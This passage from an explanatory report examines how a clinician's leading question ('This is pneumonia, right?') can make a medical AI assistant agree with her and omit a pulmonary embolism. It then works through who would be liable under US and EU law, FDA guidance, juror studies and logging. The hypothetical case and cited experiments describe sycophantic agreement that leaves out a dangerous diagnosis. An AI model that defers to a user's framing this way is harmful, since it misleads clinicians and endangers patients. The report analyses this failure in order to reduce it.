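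A doctor who reads the answer herself would lose much less than that, because most of the missing diagnoses would already be on her own list. The loss would matter more if software used the model's answer without her, for example to decide which patients doctors should see first. The model should instead answer first from the findings alone, then give a second answer that weighs her opinion as evidence.

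### Cost, durability and who must act

| Remedy | Who must act | Main cost | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching doctors | The hospital and each doctor | Staff time | Time pressure, forgetting and staff turnover |
| Correcting saved prompts | Whoever maintains them | A short review | New or edited prompts |
| Changing the system prompt | The hospital or vendor | Testing | A new model that responds differently |
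| Adding a second model | The hospital or vendor | Extra computing for each query | Passing on the doctor's framing with the facts |
| Post-training | The developer | Balanced cases, expert marking and computing | A later version trained differently |

Correcting saved prompts looks like the best use of staff time. An hour's lesson for all 2,635 users in the Duke University study would take 2,635 hours. Reviewing the 752 saved prompts at five minutes each would take about 63 hours and cover 19% of all tasks. Teaching would still be worth testing for the remaining tasks, because a good habit works with any assistant, including one from a new vendor.

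Post-training could help every hospital that uses the model, but most hospitals have to rely on the developer to do it. They can still influence it through the feedback they send. Zuo and colleagues warn that ratings from patients may reward answers that confirm their misconceptions. A doctor who rates an answer before the diagnosis is known could also reward one that confirms her own mistake. Her feedback would be more useful if she gave it after the diagnosis was known, for example from a scan.

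A hospital choosing a model should ask the vendor how often the model keeps a correct answer when a doctor wrongly objects, and how often it accepts a valid correction. The hospital should measure both rates again whenever the vendor updates the model.

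## Who answers when wording contributed to an error

Suppose the doctor in the invented case types every fact she has, including the flight and the pill, and adds "This is pneumonia, right? Which antibiotic should I start?" The assistant agrees, recommends a suitable antibiotic and doesn't mention a clot. The doctor sends the patient home without further tests. Two days later the patient collapses with a large pulmonary embolism that permanently damages her heart. The patient could sue the doctor, the hospital that supplied the assistant, the company that developed it, or all three.

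No court decision from 2025 or 2026 seems to have depended on how a clinician worded a query, so this case can only be analysed by analogy. The closest lawsuits concern patients' own conversations with ChatGPT. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor alleges that bad advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, the same disease as in this case. He also accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. Gueta (2026), in the Hebrew news report *Don't Tell the Doctor*, describes a suit by the parents of a 31-year-old engineer from Seattle. They allege that she died after following ChatGPT's plan for stopping her epilepsy drug, which included hiding the plan from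 her doctor. OpenAI responded that newer versions are better at recognising urgent situations.

In both lawsuits, the patient used the chatbot directly, but in the hypothetical case a doctor examined the patient and made the decision, so the developer could blame the doctor.

Older cases about faulty medical software offer limited help in deciding who is liable. Mello and Guha reviewed them in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024) and called the signals "somewhat faint". HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* likewise reports that no clear framework has emerged for claims against AI developers.

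### What the patient has to prove

In the US, a patient who sues for negligence generally has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty, fell below the required standard of care, and harmed her as a result. In this case nobody would seriously dispute the doctor's duty or the harm. The argument would be about the standard of care and causation, and would differ for each defendant.

| Defendant | What the patient would try to show | Likely defence |
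|---|---|---|
| Doctor | A competent doctor would have tested for a clot, and treatment would have prevented the injury | The findings fitted pneumonia, and clots after flights are rare |
| Hospital | It is responsible for the doctor's negligence, or it was careless in choosing, setting up or monitoring the assistant | It doesn't employ the doctor, or it took reasonable care |
| Developer | The assistant was defective or the developer was careless, and this led to the missed clot | The doctor had all the facts, suggested the answer and made the decision |

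The claim against the doctor depends less on the assistant than on what a competent doctor would have done for this patient, which medical experts would testify about. The patient's expert would probably say that a recent long flight, the pill and a fast heart rate called for at least a Wells score and a blood test. If the court agrees, the doctor was negligent however she worded her query. If she had ordered the blood test and followed up the result, the leading question would have done no harm.

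Her query could still be evidence of what she was thinking. "This is pneumonia, right?" suggests that she had made up her mind early. If she had written "?PE" instead, the query would show that she had considered a clot. That would help her if she then tested for one, but would look worse than the leading question if she didn't.

An AI assistant's agreement is unlikely to excuse a doctor whose wording contributed to an error. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license US doctors, advised in 2024 that doctors who use AI remain responsible for their decisions and should be able to explain why they followed its advice. Saying that the assistant agreed is a poor explanation if the doctor's question invited agreement. The guidance isn't law, but an expert witness could cite it.

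### How jurors might see the assistant's agreement

Many US malpractice cases go to a jury, and researchers have tested how jurors judge doctors who use AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 participants judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. They were more likely to blame the radiologist if AI had found it. Michael Bernstein, the lead author, says this could leave a radiologist worse off than having no AI.

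The invented doctor is in the opposite position, because her assistant made the same mistake. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that mock jurors were less likely to find a radiologist liable if the radiologist had agreed with the AI than if they had disagreed. But the podcast Code & Cure, summarizing the 2025 experiment, says a radiologist gained little protection when the AI missed the abnormality too. Both findings can be true, because agreeing with a mistaken AI looks better to jurors than overruling a correct one, but apparently not much better than making the same mistake without AI.

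Even that small benefit might not carry over to the invented doctor. The AI in these experiments interpreted a scan, whereas her assistant agreed with a diagnosis she had suggested. Once the patient's lawyer shows the jury her query, jurors may think the agreement is worthless or suspect that she was trying to protect herself from blame. Nobody seems to have tested this. Researchers could do so cheaply by giving mock jurors the same case of a missed clot with a neutral query, a leading query or no AI.

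In a later experiment, nearly 75% of mock jurors found that a radiologist who made an error after reviewing a scan once with AI had failed in the duty of care. The figure was 53% when the radiologist had reviewed the scan twice and made the same error, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. If jurors think about written queries in the same way, a doctor who records her own diagnosis before she reads the assistant's answer would be easier to defend. This is speculative, but recording the diagnosis first takes little effort.

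These findings give doctors an incentive to ask AI leading questions. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Radiology Business that radiologists have reason to avoid disagreeing with AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". A leading question makes a recorded disagreement less likely, while asking for an independent list of diagnoses, which should be safer for patients, makes one more likely. If the list includes embolism and the doctor reasonably decides against a scan, a patient who turns out to have a clot can show the jury that the software had suggested embolism.

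A hospital can reduce that problem by measuring false alarms. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that mock jurors judged radiologists less harshly for disagreeing with AI when they knew its error rates. Suppose an assistant lists embolism for 100 patients and only eight have one. If a doctor dismisses one of these warnings, jurors may think she ignored a clear warning unless they know that most are false. She would still need a medical reason for ruling out embolism in that patient.

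### A careless question that developers should expect

The developer's best argument is that the doctor misused the product. She had the information about the flight and the pill, but she suggested a diagnosis and asked for a drug. The assistant gave her a correct drug for the disease she named. If the developer had also warned users to check every answer and not to suggest a diagnosis, it would say she ignored the instructions. US courts often allow a drug or device maker to meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient, and the developer would ask the court to apply the same rule to its product.

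The patient would reply that doctors often use AI to confirm a view they already hold, as about half of the trainees Dreher and colleagues interviewed did. She could add that, by 2026, several published experiments had shown the risk of naming a wrong diagnosis.

In August 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for comments on testing medical devices that use generative AI. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the proposed tests cover paraphrased queries, resistance to false reassurance, and premature closure, which means settling on a diagnosis too early. The FDA's page for the discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, stresses that the paper is not guidance and sets no policy. A developer that skips these tests therefore breaks no rule, but it would struggle to argue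 that nobody could have foreseen that wording could contribute to an error.

HLC notes that a court may have to ask whether a wrong output was foreseeable, and whether it came from the tool, the way the clinician used it, or both. A leading query can be both careless and foreseeable. US courts have long expected carmakers to design for crashes, even those that careless drivers cause. By the same reasoning, a developer should expect some doctors to ask "This is pneumonia, right?" and make sure the answer still mentions a dangerous alternative diagnosis.

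The assistant need not resist every suggestion, because the doctor's opinion is evidence and is often right. A reasonable standard would require the answer to mention any dangerous condition that the facts in the query point to, whatever diagnosis the doctor suggests. The hypothetical doctor supplied those facts when she mentioned the flight and the pill. If she had left them out, the developer's defence would be much stronger.

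### Showing that a better design would have helped

A patient must prove more than foreseeability to win the case. JD Supra's *Leveraging risk management frameworks* quotes Mello and Guha as saying that, in most US states, a patient who claims that a complex product has a defective design must show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer. They point out that this requirement is hard to apply to AI.

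Showing that a safer design was possible may be easier for a leading query than for most AI errors. The patient doesn't have to prove that different training data would have produced a better model. She can propose that the same model also answer once from the facts alone, then test whether that answer mentions a clot. The developer would reply that a design has to be safer overall, not only for her, and could cite the experiment in *Green Shielding*, in which rewritten queries made all five models miss dangerous diagnoses more often. The patient could answer that her design keeps the original answer and adds a second. No published trial settles which of them is right.

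The patient also has to link the design to her injury. Suppose that

- the assistant mentions embolism in 80% of its answers when the query is neutral,
- a doctor acts on a correct suggestion 47.8% of the time, as in the kidney trial by Bentegeac and colleagues,
- the tests she then orders find 90% of clots, and
- prompt treatment would have prevented this injury 80% of the time.

Multiplying these gives a 28% chance that a neutral answer would have prevented the patient's injury. US civil courts normally require her to show that the defect more likely than not caused the harm, so 28% isn't enough.

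The claim against the doctor is easier to prove because it doesn't depend on the assistant. A competent doctor would have ordered the tests herself, which would have prevented the injury 72% of the time (90% of 80%). So the patient could win against the doctor and lose against the developer, even if the assistant was badly designed.

The doctor's testimony could change that, because the figure for the developer rises from 28% to 58% if she convinces the court that she would have tested at any mention of a clot. She has an obvious reason to say so, since it shifts some of the blame away from her, and the developer would look for earlier cases in which she had ignored the assistant. Some US states also compensate patients for losing a chance of recovery that was already below 50%, although mainly in claims against doctors and hospitals.

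### The hospital's part

The hospital may have to pay for the doctor's negligence if it employs her. The patient could also argue that the hospital itself was careless, because it chose the assistant, wrote or approved the system prompt and decided whether to monitor the answers. The hospital's position could be much worse if the doctor had used a department's saved prompt that ended "Confirm pneumonia and recommend an antibiotic", because the leading wording would then be the hospital's.

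There is no settled standard for how much testing a hospital should do. The policy brief *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) recommends that hospitals match their monitoring to the liability risk of each tool and negotiate licences carefully. An assistant that suggests diagnoses in an emergency department needs closer monitoring than one that finds dates in a record. The licence could state who pays if the assistant contributes to an injury, and require the developer to give notice before changing the model.

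*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers told the FDA in October 2026 that technology companies should be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because they are best equipped to evaluate them. The groups are mostly right about the model itself, which a hospital can't inspect or retrain. But the developer may never see the hospital's saved prompts, its local abbreviations or the notes its doctors paste in. Testing for errors caused by wording therefore needs both the developer and the hospital, and a licence that makes only one of them responsible will leave a gap in that testing.

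### Whether the doctor could check the advice

US law excludes some software for doctors from the definition of a medical device, which means that it doesn't need the FDA's clearance. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January 2026, explains the four conditions. The software must

- not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings,
- work with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines,
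- support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgement, and
- let her review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it.

The invented query contains only text and single measurements, so a dispute would centre on the form of the answer and whether the doctor could check it. The FDA says it doesn't intend to enforce device rules against otherwise qualifying software that gives a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". Embolism was not highly improbable in this patient, so an assistant designed to give only pneumonia in such cases would not fit that description. The FDA also excludes software intended for urgent decisions from the exemption, because doctors are unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. A developer that markets a diagnostic assistant to emergency departments may therefore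 be selling a medical device.

Independent review is weaker when the doctor asks a leading question. The doctor could confirm that the antibiotic was right for pneumonia, but she couldn't tell whether the assistant would have mentioned a clot if she hadn't named pneumonia. The guidance discusses automation bias in doctors who follow software, but in this case the assistant also went along with the diagnosis the doctor had named.

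The guidance creates no enforceable duties, and software that isn't a medical device can still harm someone and lead to a lawsuit. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy on generative AI could be months or years away.

### How the case would differ in the EU

The patient's claim against the developer would be stronger under the EU's new product liability directive. The directive covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*). Member states must write it into national law by the same date (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*). An assistant launched earlier stays under the old rules, although lawyers may well argue over whether a major model update makes it a new product.

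The directive settles whether an AI assistant counts as a product, a question that remains open in the US. Pliauskaite (2024), in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, lists stand-alone software, online software services and AI systems among the products the directive covers. The patient has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that the developer was careless. When judging whether the product was defective, the court has to consider how people could reasonably be expected to use it, so evidence that doctors often ask leading questions would bear directly on her claim.

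Under the directive, the developer also owes the patient full compensation when a defect and another person's mistake both contributed to the injury, although national law may let it recover part of that from the doctor or hospital. Pointing to the doctor's leading question therefore helps the developer against the patient's claim only if it persuades the court that the product wasn't defective or that the defect made no difference. In some US states, but not others, the doctor's share of the blame can reduce what the developer pays.

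According to Chambers' *Defective by design*, courts will presume that a product is defective if the defendant refuses to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctions in normal use. The defendant can try to rebut the presumption. If an assistant recommends an antibiotic that is correct for a disease the patient doesn't have, that probably doesn't count as an obvious malfunction, so the patient would have to rely on one of the other two grounds.

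The EU's AI Act could eventually supply the mandatory safety rule. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias and override their output. But The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Until those duties apply, a patient can't use a breach of Article 14 to trigger the presumption.

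### If the software silently rewrote the query

In a second version of the case, the doctor types the same query, but software shortens it before it reaches the model to "A 44-year-old woman has pneumonia with breathlessness, dry cough and mild fever. Which antibiotic is appropriate?" The software has left out the flight and the pill and presented the doctor's suspicion as an established diagnosis. The model recommends the same antibiotic. The doctor's screen shows her own words above the answer, so she has no reason to think the model received anything else.

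Her position improves only slightly. She still knew about the flight and the pill, so a court that thinks a competent doctor would have tested for a clot should still find her negligent. But she can now say that she gave the assistant every relevant fact and reasonably assumed it had considered them, which makes her reliance on the answer look less careless.

The company that built the rewriter is in a much worse position. The patient no longer has to explain sycophancy to a jury, because she can put the two texts side by side and show that the rewrite left out the flight. The safer alternatives are also obvious, since the software could have shown the doctor the rewrite or passed on the original. A general warning to check the answer is a weak defence when the doctor couldn't see what the software had changed. The rewrite also conflicts with the FDA's advice that software should identify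 the inputs behind a recommendation and not omit material information from those inputs.

If the hospital added the rewriter to an assistant it bought, it could be liable even if it wasn't careless. Under the EU directive, someone who substantially modifies a product and puts it into service can count as its manufacturer. Lawyers would argue about whether adding a rewriter is a substantial modification.

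A separate company that supplied only the underlying model would have a better defence, because its model gave a reasonable answer to the question it received. This fits the approach in the FDA's discussion paper, under which, as Covington explains, the maker of the finished device has to evaluate that device, not just the foundation model inside it. A hospital or vendor that has placed a rewriter in front of the model therefore shouldn't rely on tests of the model alone.

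Even an obvious fault may not have caused the injury. Suppose the assistant mentions embolism in 30% of its answers to the doctor's original leading query and in 5% after the rewrite. It would probably have left out embolism even without the rewriter. The company could then argue that the rewrite made no difference because the model's answer would have followed the doctor's leading wording. If one company made the whole assistant, the patient can reply that the fair comparison is with an assistant that neither rewrites queries badly nor follows leading wording. If the hospital made the rewriter and a vendor made the rest, each could blame the other's software.

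### What the logs would prove

Without logs, the patient might never learn that the software had rewritten the doctor's query. The doctor would remember including the flight, and the answer would look like an ordinary mistake by the model. The table shows what each record could establish.

| Record | What it can show | Whom it may help |
|---|---|---|
| The query as written | Which facts the doctor supplied and whether she suggested the diagnosis | The doctor if she mentioned the flight, the developer if she didn't |
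| Everything the model received | The rewrite, the system prompt and any pasted notes | The patient, and any defendant who didn't write the misleading part |
| The answer as displayed | Whether it mentioned a clot or missing information | The patient if it didn't, the developer if it did |
| Times of the query, answer and drug order | Whether the doctor could have relied on the answer | The developer if she ordered the antibiotic first |
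| Model version and settings | What an expert needs in order to repeat the query | Whichever side the repeat supports |

If the hospital saves only the query and the answer, anyone reading the log will wrongly blame the model, because it will look as if the model received the mention of the flight and didn't use it. Saving only the rewrite makes it look as if the doctor left the flight out.

Logs record what happened, but proving causation also requires evidence of what would have happened with different wording. An expert can estimate that by running a neutral version of the query many times on the same model. If the model mentions embolism in 16 of 20 answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. The chance that a neutral answer would have prevented the injury is then between 42% and 66%, using the earlier assumptions about tests and treatment and assuming the doctor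 would certainly have acted. That range includes 50%, so 20 runs can't establish whether a neutral answer would more likely than not have prevented the injury. If the model mentions embolism in 160 of 200 answers, the range narrows to 53–61%, which favours the patient. The extra 180 runs would cost very little compared with a lawsuit.

None of this works if the developer has withdrawn the model. According to Innolitics, the FDA's discussion paper raises the possibility of a voluntary file in which developers would describe, among other things, their commitments to announce updates and whether audit logs are available. Until such a file exists, a hospital should ask for its licence to include notice of updates, access to audit logs, and continued access to old versions for investigating injuries. It should also keep its own copy of the logs, since the developer may become its opponent in court.

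A patient will usually have to get the logs from the people she is suing. Medical records are already often disputed in malpractice cases, and Griffin (2021) observed in *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Health Care* that electronic records with AI features were playing a growing role in those cases. In the EU, a developer that refuses to hand over relevant logs risks a presumption that its product was defective. It's less clear what happens if the developer never kept any. US courts can penalise a party that destroys evidence after it has reason to expect a lawsuit, so a hospital that automatically deletes logs needs a way to stop the deletion when a patient is harmed.

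Logging could also make doctors' queries worse. A doctor who knows that a lawyer may read her words might stop writing "I am not confident", even though experiments by Lopez and colleagues found that this hedge made models less likely to repeat harmful steps. Hospitals should tell doctors what they record, and explain that admitting doubt and then doing a sensible test is good evidence of care. They also have to keep the logs at least until the time limit for a claim has passed, often several years.
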